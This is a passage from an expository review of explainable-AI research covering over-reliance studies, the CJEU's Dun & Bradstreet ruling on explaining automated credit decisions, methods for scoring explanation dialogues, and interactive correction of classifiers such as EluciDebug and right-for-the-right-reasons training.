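Several later experiments also found that explanations make people agree with a model more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points because people accepted more correct advice. How often they overrode wrong advice did not differ significantly (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

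*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a different result from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People given a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's predictions and 60% for the model alone. The explanations made people more likely both to accept the model's correct answers and to recover from its wrong ones.

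The type of task may account for the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation and may find the mistake. An explanation of a loan prediction describes what the model relied on, but nothing in the applicant's file shows whether they will repay. Even if the officer fully understands why the model predicts default, the prediction may be wrong.

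Sources may reduce over-reliance where explanations alone do not. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) varied whether a language model's answers came with explanations and clickable sources. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations could increase reliance, while sources helped people reject incorrect answers. Both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a problem for a dialogue that depends on those questions.

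Feedback seems to matter even more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on advice from AI. When participants did not learn the right answers, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Participants adjusted their reliance only when told the truth after each answer. Conversation gave true claims an advantage over false ones only if the participant was already confident of the truth.

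He and colleagues describe no such feedback in their procedure, and real loan officers get only part of it. They find out if a borrower defaults, but never whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. The applicant is one of the few people who can tell the lender that a refusal was a mistake.

### What the EU's highest court requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

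A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency cited trade secrecy and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided also suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this account was false and asked the CJEU what CK was entitled to know.

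The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data. In explanation-dialogue terms, the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise, easy to understand, and show CK which of her personal data the agency used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and the agency must explain the system even if it is complex.

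The main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The judgment therefore ties an explanation's adequacy to a particular purpose, much as Leake did. It also allows for counterfactual explanations, since the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The agency would also have to explain any difference between its account and its actual rating, which seemed to contradict each other.

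It is less clear how CK could check such an explanation, since a short explanation is easier to understand but harder to verify. A court-appointed expert had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year, and the Austrian court thought she could verify the agency's statements only with this information. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets offers a partial solution. A company that claims information is secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

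A lender might try to avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes an earlier ruling that makes this harder. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender whose staff accept an outside agency's score almost every time would struggle to deny that they draw strongly on it. Over-reliance by loan officers could therefore help bring an applicant within the GDPR's protection.

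### One dialogue, two tests

Loan 4 in the invented example shows how an explanation could satisfy the law and still fail the loan officer. The applicant was creditworthy, and the officer was ready to approve the loan but refused it after seeing the model's prediction. Suppose the score counts as an automated decision, and an explainer tells the applicant which data the model used. It also tells her that she was refused mainly because she had no credit history, and that she would have been approved with a history of repaid loans. She knows she repaid a car loan in another country, so she has grounds to contest the decision. If the explanation is faithful, it would probably meet the CJEU's requirements.

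The officer could have read the same explanation before deciding. It gives a true and sensible reason for the prediction, which makes it easier for the officer to abandon a correct decision. To reject the prediction, the officer needed other information, such as how often applicants without a credit history repay their loans.

The reverse could happen on loan 9, which the officer wrongly wanted to approve and the model correctly rejected. Suppose the officer learns from the explainer that 95 of the last 100 similar applicants defaulted, and so refuses the loan. The explanation would have led to the right decision, but it would not tell the applicant which of his data the model used or what would have changed the result. He is entitled to know this even though the refusal was right.

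An evaluator therefore needs a separate test for each of them. For officers, the test can measure RAIR and RSR on a set of cases that includes more than three wrong predictions. For applicants, researchers could give people files with known errors, let them question the explainer about a refusal, and count how many find a valid reason to contest it. Satisfaction would be a poor substitute here too, because an applicant who finds a wrong refusal convincing sees no reason to contest it.

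## Scoring dialogues without asking the explainee

Testing loan officers and applicants separately is slow and expensive. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people to compare two ways of presenting explanations, but could use results from only 107 of them. Developers who change their explainer every week cannot run a study like that each time.

Researchers need far more judgments to train an explainer on the scores than to evaluate it. For example, if they generate four answers to each of 10,000 questions and reward the best one, they need 40,000 judgments, and they need new ones as the explainer changes. They have therefore tried to get scores from people who only read the transcript, programs that imitate those readers, and language models that play the explainee.

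### Reading success off a transcript

In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024), Alshomary, Lange and colleagues studied 399 dialogues from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The person who posted the question is the explainee, and someone who replied is the explainer. The dialogues have at least six turns and average 8.7. Both speakers are people, so there is no explained model to check the answers against for faithfulness.

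Three editors hired through a freelance site labeled every turn in three ways:

- its explanation move, such as requesting an explanation or testing understanding (10 options)
- its dialogue act, such as asking a question or disagreeing (10 options)
- its relation to the main topic (4 options)

They also scored the quality of each dialogue from 1 (the explanation failed and no understanding was visible) to 5 (the explanation was fully satisfactory and understanding was clearly visible). The editors' scores agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. About a quarter of the dialogues got the lowest score and a quarter the highest.

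Alshomary and colleagues compared these conversations with 65 dialogues in which experts explained a topic to people with different levels of knowledge. In the expert dialogues, 7.2% of turns were used to test the explainee's prior knowledge and 3.6% to test their understanding. On Reddit, both figures were 0.5%. This supports the suspicion that Madumal and colleagues found no examination stage because of the transcripts they chose, since people who set out to teach do occasionally check whether the other person has understood.

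The Reddit dialogues also contained more disagreement, which was closely related to the quality scores. Dialogues that scored 1 contained 59% of the turns expressing disagreement, while those that scored 5 contained only 2%. More surprisingly, 9 of the 17 turns that tested understanding were in dialogues that scored 1. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers may test understanding only after an explanation has failed. Seventeen turns are too few to settle this, but a program trained on such data might give a dialogue a lower score because the explainer tested understanding, even though doing so is a good teaching habit.

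They then trained two language models to predict the quality score from the transcript. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses most. Always guessing the average score gave an error of 1.60, and the better model reduced this to 1.34 using only the text. The best result, 1.28, came from a model that also received automatically predicted labels for the moves, acts and topics. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.05 points on the five-point scale.

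The predictions are accurate enough to help find the worst conversations in a large collection, but not to choose between two answers of similar quality. The models were small, and a current one might do better. The predictions were already fairly good after 70% of a dialogue, so an explainer could use them as a warning to try something else before the person gives up.

### Did the explainee understand?

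Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce the editors' scores. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the editors were guessing what the explainee had understood, and that such guesses are sometimes wrong. The editors' guesses were similar (alpha of 0.61), but the same polite reply could have misled them all.

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) distinguishes how well explainees think they understand (subjective understanding) from how well they actually do (objective understanding). An annotator's rating measures neither directly. An explainee may write "Got it, thanks!" after misunderstanding completely, or leave without replying after understanding everything. The chat users in the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues did better on the final test without feeling that they had understood more, so their messages might have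 given an annotator little evidence of their understanding.

The quality scale also mixes satisfaction with understanding, which don't always go together. When Ana, the bank customer, objected that she had used her usual phone, her disagreement led to the discovery of the blank field. A predictor that had learned the pattern from Reddit would probably lower the dialogue's score because she disagreed.

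To find out how well these ratings reflect understanding, researchers could test explainees after the dialogue and check whether annotators who read only the transcript can tell who passed. The Reddit collection does not allow this comparison because nobody tested the users.

### When experts and laypeople disagree

Raters can judge whether an answer is accurate without guessing what anyone understood. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) took 20 exchanges from an earlier study of an explainer for credit and diabetes models. The original answers used templates, and the researchers had a GPT model write alternatives from the same information. They then asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate both versions from 1 to 5, using only the information on the screen and counting anything an answer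 added to it as incorrect.

Both groups found the language model's answers significantly more coherent, plausible and useful. Their ratings of factual correctness were different.

| Type of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Background knowledge about the subject | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
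| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| SHAP attributions | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

According to the abstract, experts judged the language model's answers to be less accurate than the templates, while laypeople judged them to be more accurate. Only the difference among experts is statistically significant (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.42 among laypeople), so it is safer to conclude that experts saw a problem that laypeople, on average, did not.

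The problem was worst for SHAP. The language model had received a text description of a bar chart whose direction the designers had flipped to make it easier for users to read. Its instructions explained the flipped direction, but it sometimes applied the usual direction and treated blue bars as negative. The laypeople's accuracy ratings also fell for these answers, though not significantly (p = 0.09), and they still preferred these answers to the templates.

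The accuracy ratings are an unreliable basis for judging any single answer. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, agreement (alpha) was only 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, barely better than chance. Technical faults left many sets of ratings incomplete, and only seven people rated all 20 exchanges. The significance tests also treated many ratings from the same few people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

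### The trouble with averaging

Suppose a developer pools everyone's accuracy ratings to decide which version to use. If experts supply 50% of the ratings, the templates score higher than the language model, 4.06 to 3.80. If experts supply 10%, the language model scores higher, 3.79 to 3.68. The ranking flips when experts supply about 22% of the ratings, so the developer's choice would depend on whom they recruited.

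An answer that misreads a SHAP chart is wrong even if nobody notices. To judge accuracy, developers should therefore rely on people who can check the answer, or compare it directly with the data it is supposed to describe. An automatic judge trained on pooled ratings, mostly from laypeople, could learn to miss the errors that laypeople miss.

Usefulness depends on the audience, and experts and laypeople can only guess what will help the other group. Averaging their ratings could hide that an answer helps one group and confuses the other, so it makes sense to report the groups separately. In this study, both groups found the language model's answers more useful, including some that contained errors.

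### A language model as the judge

A program can read both an answer and the data behind it, so it seems well suited to comparing them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with SimXAI, the conversational layer that puts the results of explanation functions into words. They had an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 judge SimXAI's answers and counted how often its verdict matched a human annotator's.

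| Judgment | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Is the answer faithful to the function's output? | About 90% |
| Does the question depend on the earlier conversation? | About 90% for the sentiment model, 76.6% for the heart-rate model |
| Does the answer use the earlier conversation correctly? | More than 80% |

The 90% agreement on faithfulness to the output is less impressive because more than 91% of SimXAI's answers were faithful. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with the annotator about as often as the language model did. The same is true of the use of context, where over 90% of the answers were correct.

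A developer needs to know how many errors the judge catches. Suppose 92 answers out of 100 are faithful and the judge agrees with the annotator on 90. It might have caught all 8 errors and wrongly flagged 10 faithful answers, or missed all 8 and wrongly flagged 2. Agreement is 90% in both cases, but only the first judge would be useful for finding answers to recheck.

The next step tests whether the answer used the earlier conversation correctly, and it includes only questions that depend on that conversation. If the judge misclassifies nearly a quarter of the questions, as the 76.6% figure suggests, some follow-ups will skip the test and some self-contained questions will enter it. The lower figure also shows that a judge may work less well for one subject than for another.

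The judge and the model that wrote SimXAI's answers are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so they may share weaknesses. A stronger judge might do better, but Nguyen and colleagues did not compare judges. They suggest using automatic judgments for initial comparisons between systems.

Developers can test a judge with little effort by planting errors. They could take answers that people have confirmed as faithful, change a number or reverse the direction of an effect in half of them, and count how many altered answers the judge catches and how many unaltered ones it rejects. The planted errors should include mistakes that language models really make, such as the misread SHAP charts, because invented errors may be easier to detect.

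### Simulated explainees

A language model can also take a simulatability test in place of the explainee. Thousands of these tests cost less than a small user study. But in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that the simulated explainee can score well without relying on the explanations.

Four language models played the explainee and predicted a classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The classifiers sorted texts such as film reviews, news stories and short biographies. The explainees always saw a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. In some conditions they also saw explanations, 20 examples of the classifier's predictions, or both.

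The researchers chose equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and wrong. A simulated explainee that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. Yet with no examples or explanations, the simulated explainees scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On 20 texts, a score of 0.7 means 14 answers that match the classifier's labels. At most 10 of these can come from texts the classifier got right, so at least 4 match its mistakes. This is probably because some ambiguous texts mislead both models in the same way.

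For three of the four simulators, even the most helpful explanations generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, usually did worse with explanations. The quality of the explanations also seemed to make little difference. For the label "dentist", one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence in favor, while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against. The first list is much more informative about dentists, but the two methods had the same average score on the set of biographies that included dentists.

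The simulators failed most clearly on IMDB film reviews. Without examples, they matched the true label for over 90% of the reviews but the classifier's label for only about half. They were judging the sentiment of the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. In the earlier example, such a simulator would call "The finest comedy of the year" positive, even when told that the classifier treats "finest" as negative. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

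People can take this shortcut too, but a language model can take it more often because it already knows how to do many tasks. Explanations helped most when the simulators had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful.

### A control for leaked labels

An earlier method was meant to block the shortcut by hiding the label names. The simulator sees "Class 0" and "Class 1" instead of "dentist" and "surgeon", so it has to work out what the classes mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut, because an explanation can raise the score just by revealing which label is which.

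They demonstrate it with a fake explanation that only names the predicted class. If the classifier labels someone a surgeon, the explanation is "surgeon", which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. When the simulator could see the real label names, the fake explanation made no significant difference. When the names were hidden, it beat every real explanation method, with an average score 2.2 percentage points above the best of them and 13.8 points above the score with no explanation.

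Poché and colleagues recommend including this control whenever the labels are hidden, because an explanation method that does no better than the control may only be revealing the label names. They also recommend using several simulators, unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and more cases in which the classifier is wrong. Adding such cases makes it harder for a simulator to succeed by giving the true label, but it can still succeed by making the same mistakes as the classifier, so a comparison without explanations is still necessary.

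These experiments do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, because some explanations may have contained little useful information. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A larger model might follow an explanation more closely, or it might be even better at solving the task without one.

### Comparing simulated and real explainees

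In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave similar tasks to language models and people. The explained models, which included GPT-4, answered yes/no questions and explained their answers. The explainee then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it.

Explanations raised a weaker simulated explainee's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. For 28 human volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A developer relying on the simulators would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations taught people and missed the growing gap between people's confidence and their accuracy.

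The gains are not directly comparable in size, because the language models' averages include explanations from two other models. The language models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. But on the questions that people also answered, the simulated explainee made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time; random guessing would produce 50% agreement on yes/no answers.

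Here explanations helped the simulators much more than they helped people, but in the experiments by Poché and colleagues they hardly helped the simulators at all. A simulated explainee can thus overestimate or underestimate how much an explanation helps people, so developers cannot correct its scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

A language model standing in for the explainee may be able to rank explanations. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five studies of people and had 14 language models take part in them. The studies covered different purposes of explanation, such as teaching people, helping them rely on a model appropriately and helping them improve it. The rank correlation between the models' results and the human results averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. All 14 models had a positive average across the five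 studies.

This is encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three has a 50% chance of a positive correlation. The results also varied by task. In the study of improving a model, two of the newer language models ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the human order. In a text-classification task, the language models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. They recommend using simulated explainees alongside user studies, not in place of them.

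### Which judgments to automate

A program can make some judgments without a language model or a human rater. It can rerun the fraud model to check what an explainer tells Ana about a recognized phone. It can also check whether the explainer called the right function on test questions with known answers, and whether the numbers in a reply match those the function returned.

A language model can judge whether an answer's wording preserves the function's output, provided it catches errors planted in explanations of the same type and subject. People should still check a sample of the answers it approves, since any errors it missed will be among them.

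Simulated explainees are best used to choose which explanation designs to test with people. A developer with ten ways of presenting an explanation could use them to pick two or three for a user study, if those clearly beat both no explanation and an explanation that only names the label. This could still discard a design that people would have found helpful, so one or two lower-ranked designs are also worth including.

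To find out whether someone has understood an explanation or will make a better decision because of it, developers have to test the people it is for, such as loan officers and applicants. AI experts and annotators reading the transcript can't take these tests in their place. A developer who has scored 40,000 answers automatically could give a few hundred of them to the intended users and check whether the higher-scoring answers help more. They would have to repeat this check as the explainer changes, because training an explainer to raise a score may raise it without helping anyone.

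## Correcting a classifier through its explanations

Evaluating an explanation dialogue does not change the explained model. Researchers have used people's reactions to explanations to correct classifiers in two main ways. In EluciDebug, people adjust the words that an email program relies on. In explanatory interactive learning, they mark the parts of an image that should not matter. In both, the system shows an explanation, the person corrects it in a fixed format, and the model changes. The person cannot ask a follow-up question or say why the correction is right, so these systems test only the corrective feedback at the end of an explanation dialogue.

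### Adjusting the words an email program uses

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug as an example of "explanatory debugging", in which a system explains its predictions to the user and the user explains corrections back. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), this was the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive model training.

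EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows which words affected the prediction and how strongly. Another panel lists all the words the classifier uses, and each word has one bar per folder. Users can add or remove a word, drag its bars up or down, and undo any change.

The classifier is a multinomial naive Bayes model. For each folder, it starts with the folder's share of the training messages and multiplies this by the probability of every word in the new message, once for each time the word occurs. The folder with the larger product wins. The probability of a word in a folder is:

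Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

- F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages.
- p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Without it, a word that had never occurred in a folder would make the whole product zero.
- The sums in the denominator cover all the words the classifier uses.

Dragging a bar changes p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur a total of 40 times in each folder's training messages, so the denominator is 10 + 40 = 50. The folders are the same size. A new message about a baseball pitcher contains "Canadian" and "inning" once each. (The numbers are invented.)

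| | Hockey | Baseball, before | Baseball, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canadian" | (1 + 9)/50 = 0.200 | (1 + 1)/50 = 0.040 | (1 + 1)/60 = 0.033 |
| "inning" | (1 + 0)/50 = 0.020 | (1 + 3)/50 = 0.080 | (11 + 3)/60 = 0.233 |
| Product | 0.0040 | 0.0032 | 0.0078 |

At first the classifier predicts hockey, with a probability of 0.0040/(0.0040 + 0.0032) = 56%. The user sees that "inning" has too little influence and drags the word's baseball bar up, which raises p from 1 to 11. The classifier now predicts baseball, with a probability of 66%.

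The user could also have corrected the prediction by labeling the message as baseball, but a label doesn't include the reason for the answer, so the classifier would have counted both words as evidence for baseball. "Canadian" favored hockey by 5 to 1 before the label and would have favored it by only about 3.5 to 1 afterwards, although the user had no objection to how the classifier treated that word.

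Labels added later can also weaken the effect of a correction. If the user labels many more baseball messages and "inning" occurs 30 times in them, 11 imaginary occurrences no longer make much difference. EluciDebug prevents this by raising p in proportion to F, in this case to 110.

### Half an hour of sorting messages

Kulesza and colleagues tested the system with 77 people, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. The classifier started with five training messages in each folder, and another 1,185 messages were unsorted. Participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

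| Average | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | None |
| F1 score of the classifier they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when retrained on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if the classifier finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few wrong ones there.

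EluciDebug's users had better classifiers on the first measure. They also removed, on average, seven of the ten words the program had selected automatically. But the labels-only group's classifiers could use only ten words at a time, and participants in that group could not add more. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, using only the labels, the labels-only group's classifiers were better.

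Each action in EluciDebug improved the classifier about twice as much as an action in the labels-only version (0.34 against 0.16 percentage points of F1). For the same number of actions, the labels-only group never did better than the EluciDebug group. However, labeling is quick, so the labels-only group could do much more of it in half an hour. Correcting the words is most useful when there are few messages to label, for example when someone has just created a folder for a new project.

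To test understanding, the researchers gave participants three training messages about swimming and tennis, then asked how the classifier would sort 12 new messages and why. They graded only the reasons. EluciDebug's users scored 52% higher than the other group, mostly because they identified words that affected the prediction but had no obvious connection to either sport. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

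This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. During the test, EluciDebug's users had a sheet showing the important words, while the other group had only the training messages. Those with the sheet may have read some of the reasons off it, much as people read answers from TalkToModel.

Kulesza and colleagues also report that participants with higher understanding scores tended to produce better classifiers (ρ = 0.28). But they calculated this correlation across both groups, and EluciDebug's users scored higher on both measures. The correlation could therefore appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

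### Penalizing the wrong reasons

A user can correct Naive Bayes directly because it has a separate number for each word in each folder, but a neural network that classifies photographs has no single number for "the background" that a user could change. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) instead correct the network by changing its training objective.

They were concerned about confounders, features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the real task. In one case they cite, a model learned to predict a lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care.

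Someone first marks the parts of the input that should not matter. Training then minimizes this loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term penalizes wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class.
- The second term penalizes wrong reasons. The derivative measures how much the network's output changes when pixel j of image n changes slightly. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not, so only marked pixels add to the penalty.
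- The third term keeps the network's weights, θᵢ, small. This is a common way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for one image. The first term is then −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. If λ₁ is 1 and two background pixels have derivatives of 0.1 and −0.3, the second term is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A leaf pixel with a derivative of 2 adds nothing to this term, because nobody marked it. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network less sensitive to the background.

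Ross and colleagues penalize irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding relevant ones because they do not know how large the derivatives for relevant pixels should be. The penalty is soft, so the network can still use a pixel marked as irrelevant if it is useful enough. That offers some protection if someone marked the pixel by mistake.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without corrections, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, it did as well on the test as a network trained on ordinary digits, which scored 96%.

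Marking images takes work, but a small number may be enough. In another experiment, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Switching it to the other rule took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

Ross and colleagues also propose a method for people who do not know in advance what is irrelevant. The program trains a network, then trains another with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most. An expert can then choose among several networks that are accurate for different reasons. With the digits, the second network already avoided the gray squares.

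### Adding altered examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned corrections of this kind into a repeated exchange, which they call explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, works as follows:

1. The program chooses an example that it expects to be informative, often one the classifier is unsure about.
2. It shows the user the example, the classifier's prediction and an explanation from LIME.
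3. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program adds the example to the training data, together with altered copies if the user marked anything, and retrains the classifier.

The third step separates whether the classifier's answer is right from whether its reason is right. If a classifier correctly identifies a horse from the photographer's tag in the corner of the image, a user who could only supply labels would have nothing to correct.

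An altered copy keeps the label but changes the part that the user marked. If a network uses the tag to recognize horses, it will do badly on copies with random pixels in place of the tag, so training pushes it toward other features. This works with any kind of classifier, whereas the penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* needs a differentiable one. However, someone has to decide what to put in place of the marked part.

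Teso and Kersting tested altered copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing, which had small patches in the corners like those on the digits. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, give the results for both sets of images:

| Accuracy | No correction | 1 altered copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
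| Training images (the patch reveals the label) | 97% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Test images (the patch is random) | 48% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Adding one copy of each training image achieved most of the gain. Adding five made the training set six times as large but did no better than adding three. The corrections came from a program that simulated a perfect user, always marking the whole patch and nothing else.

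Corrections have little effect on some models. Teso and Kersting tested altered copies on two versions of a simple linear classifier, using the problem with two equally good rules. The version designed to rely on few features moved toward whichever rule the corrections favored, but the standard version hardly changed.

### Leaves on a nutrient gel

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to a real scientific problem, detecting Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed them over five days. They trained one network on ordinary color images and another on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some that people cannot see.

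The hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy leaves and on infected ones, was 99%. This is a better measure than ordinary accuracy here because 79% of the images showed infected leaves, so a classifier that labelled every image "infected" would be 79% accurate.

A score of 99% was suspicious for such a difficult task, especially since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers produced heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the network. It relied on the leaf itself in healthy samples but on the gel in infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel was a confounder because it reflected light differently under infected leaves. A network that needed the gel would be useless in a farmer's field, where there is none.

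A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf in every image. They then retrained the network with a modified version of the penalty, which applied to the network's last image-processing layer instead of to individual pixels.

The new heatmaps showed the hyperspectral network relying only on the leaf, and often on the spots themselves. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. The correction did not fully work on the network for ordinary color images, which still used the background at every penalty strength the researchers tried. They suggest that color images contain too little information about the leaf.

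The biologist examined the network's explanations once and gave one rule for all the images, so the process was hardly interactive. Schramowski and colleagues themselves say they simulated the interaction.

### Why a better model can score worse

The drop to 95% is consistent with a successful correction. All the images came from the same laboratory, so the gel predicted the disease in the test images just as it had in training. The gel therefore gave the network reliable information beyond what the leaf provided, and a network that stops using such information will usually lose some accuracy.

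A drop in test accuracy does not prove that a correction worked either, because damaging a network would lower its accuracy too. Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognized horses from a source tag in the corner of the photograph, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. We cannot tell from this drop alone whether the network got better at recognizing horses.

To find out, the tester needs images in which the confounder no longer predicts the label. The clothing test images meet this condition because their patches are shaded at random, and on them the corrections raised accuracy from 48% to as much as 85%. For the leaves, the ideal test would use photographs taken elsewhere, without the gel. The researchers had none, so they replaced the background of each test image with a uniform color.

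| Balanced accuracy of the hyperspectral network | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background color | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average color of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better with either replacement. In the last row, the original network scored no better than a classifier that gave every image the same label.

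The table also suggests that the correction was incomplete. A network that ignored the background would have scored 95% in all three tests, because the leaves were the same. The corrected network's accuracy fell by 8 points with one background and 13 with the other, although its heatmaps showed it relying only on the leaf. This may be because the penalty applied to a late layer of the network, where the values for a position on the leaf can already contain information from the gel around it.

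The heatmaps were weak evidence in any case, because the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty by looking at them. They had a good reason not to choose it by accuracy on held-out images. Ross and colleagues point out that if those images share the confounder, accuracy can favor a network that still uses it. They recommend choosing a strength that makes the first two terms of the loss roughly equal.

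Marking the background also cannot remove a confounder in the leaf itself. The researchers sprayed the infected plants with spores and kept them in plastic bags for two days, but describe the healthy plants only as untreated. If two days in a bag changed the leaves, a network could rely entirely on the leaf and still be detecting the effects of the bag rather than the disease. Testing the network on leaves that caught the disease naturally would reveal this, but replacing the background would not.

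All of this depends on the explanation being faithful. If a heatmap highlights the leaf when the network uses the gel, the biologist has no reason to correct the network. Schramowski and colleagues list two assumptions for their method, that explanations are faithful and that the user's feedback is reliable. *Right for Better Reasons* criticizes the derivatives used by Ross and colleagues for only approximating the boundary between the network's classes.

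### When the correction is wrong

User feedback can also make predictions worse, which is partly why Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug an undo button. They cite *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009), which reports three experiments on letting users tell a system more than whether it was right or wrong.

EluciDebug's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose "Toronto" occurs four times in each folder, so it favors neither. A hockey fan thinks of the Maple Leafs, forgets that Toronto also has a baseball team, and raises p for "Toronto" in the hockey folder from 1 to 11. Its probability there rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and each mention now favors hockey by 2.5 to 1. Because the classifier multiplies by the probability each time the word occurs, three mentions of "Toronto" in a baseball message favor hockey by almost 16 to 1.

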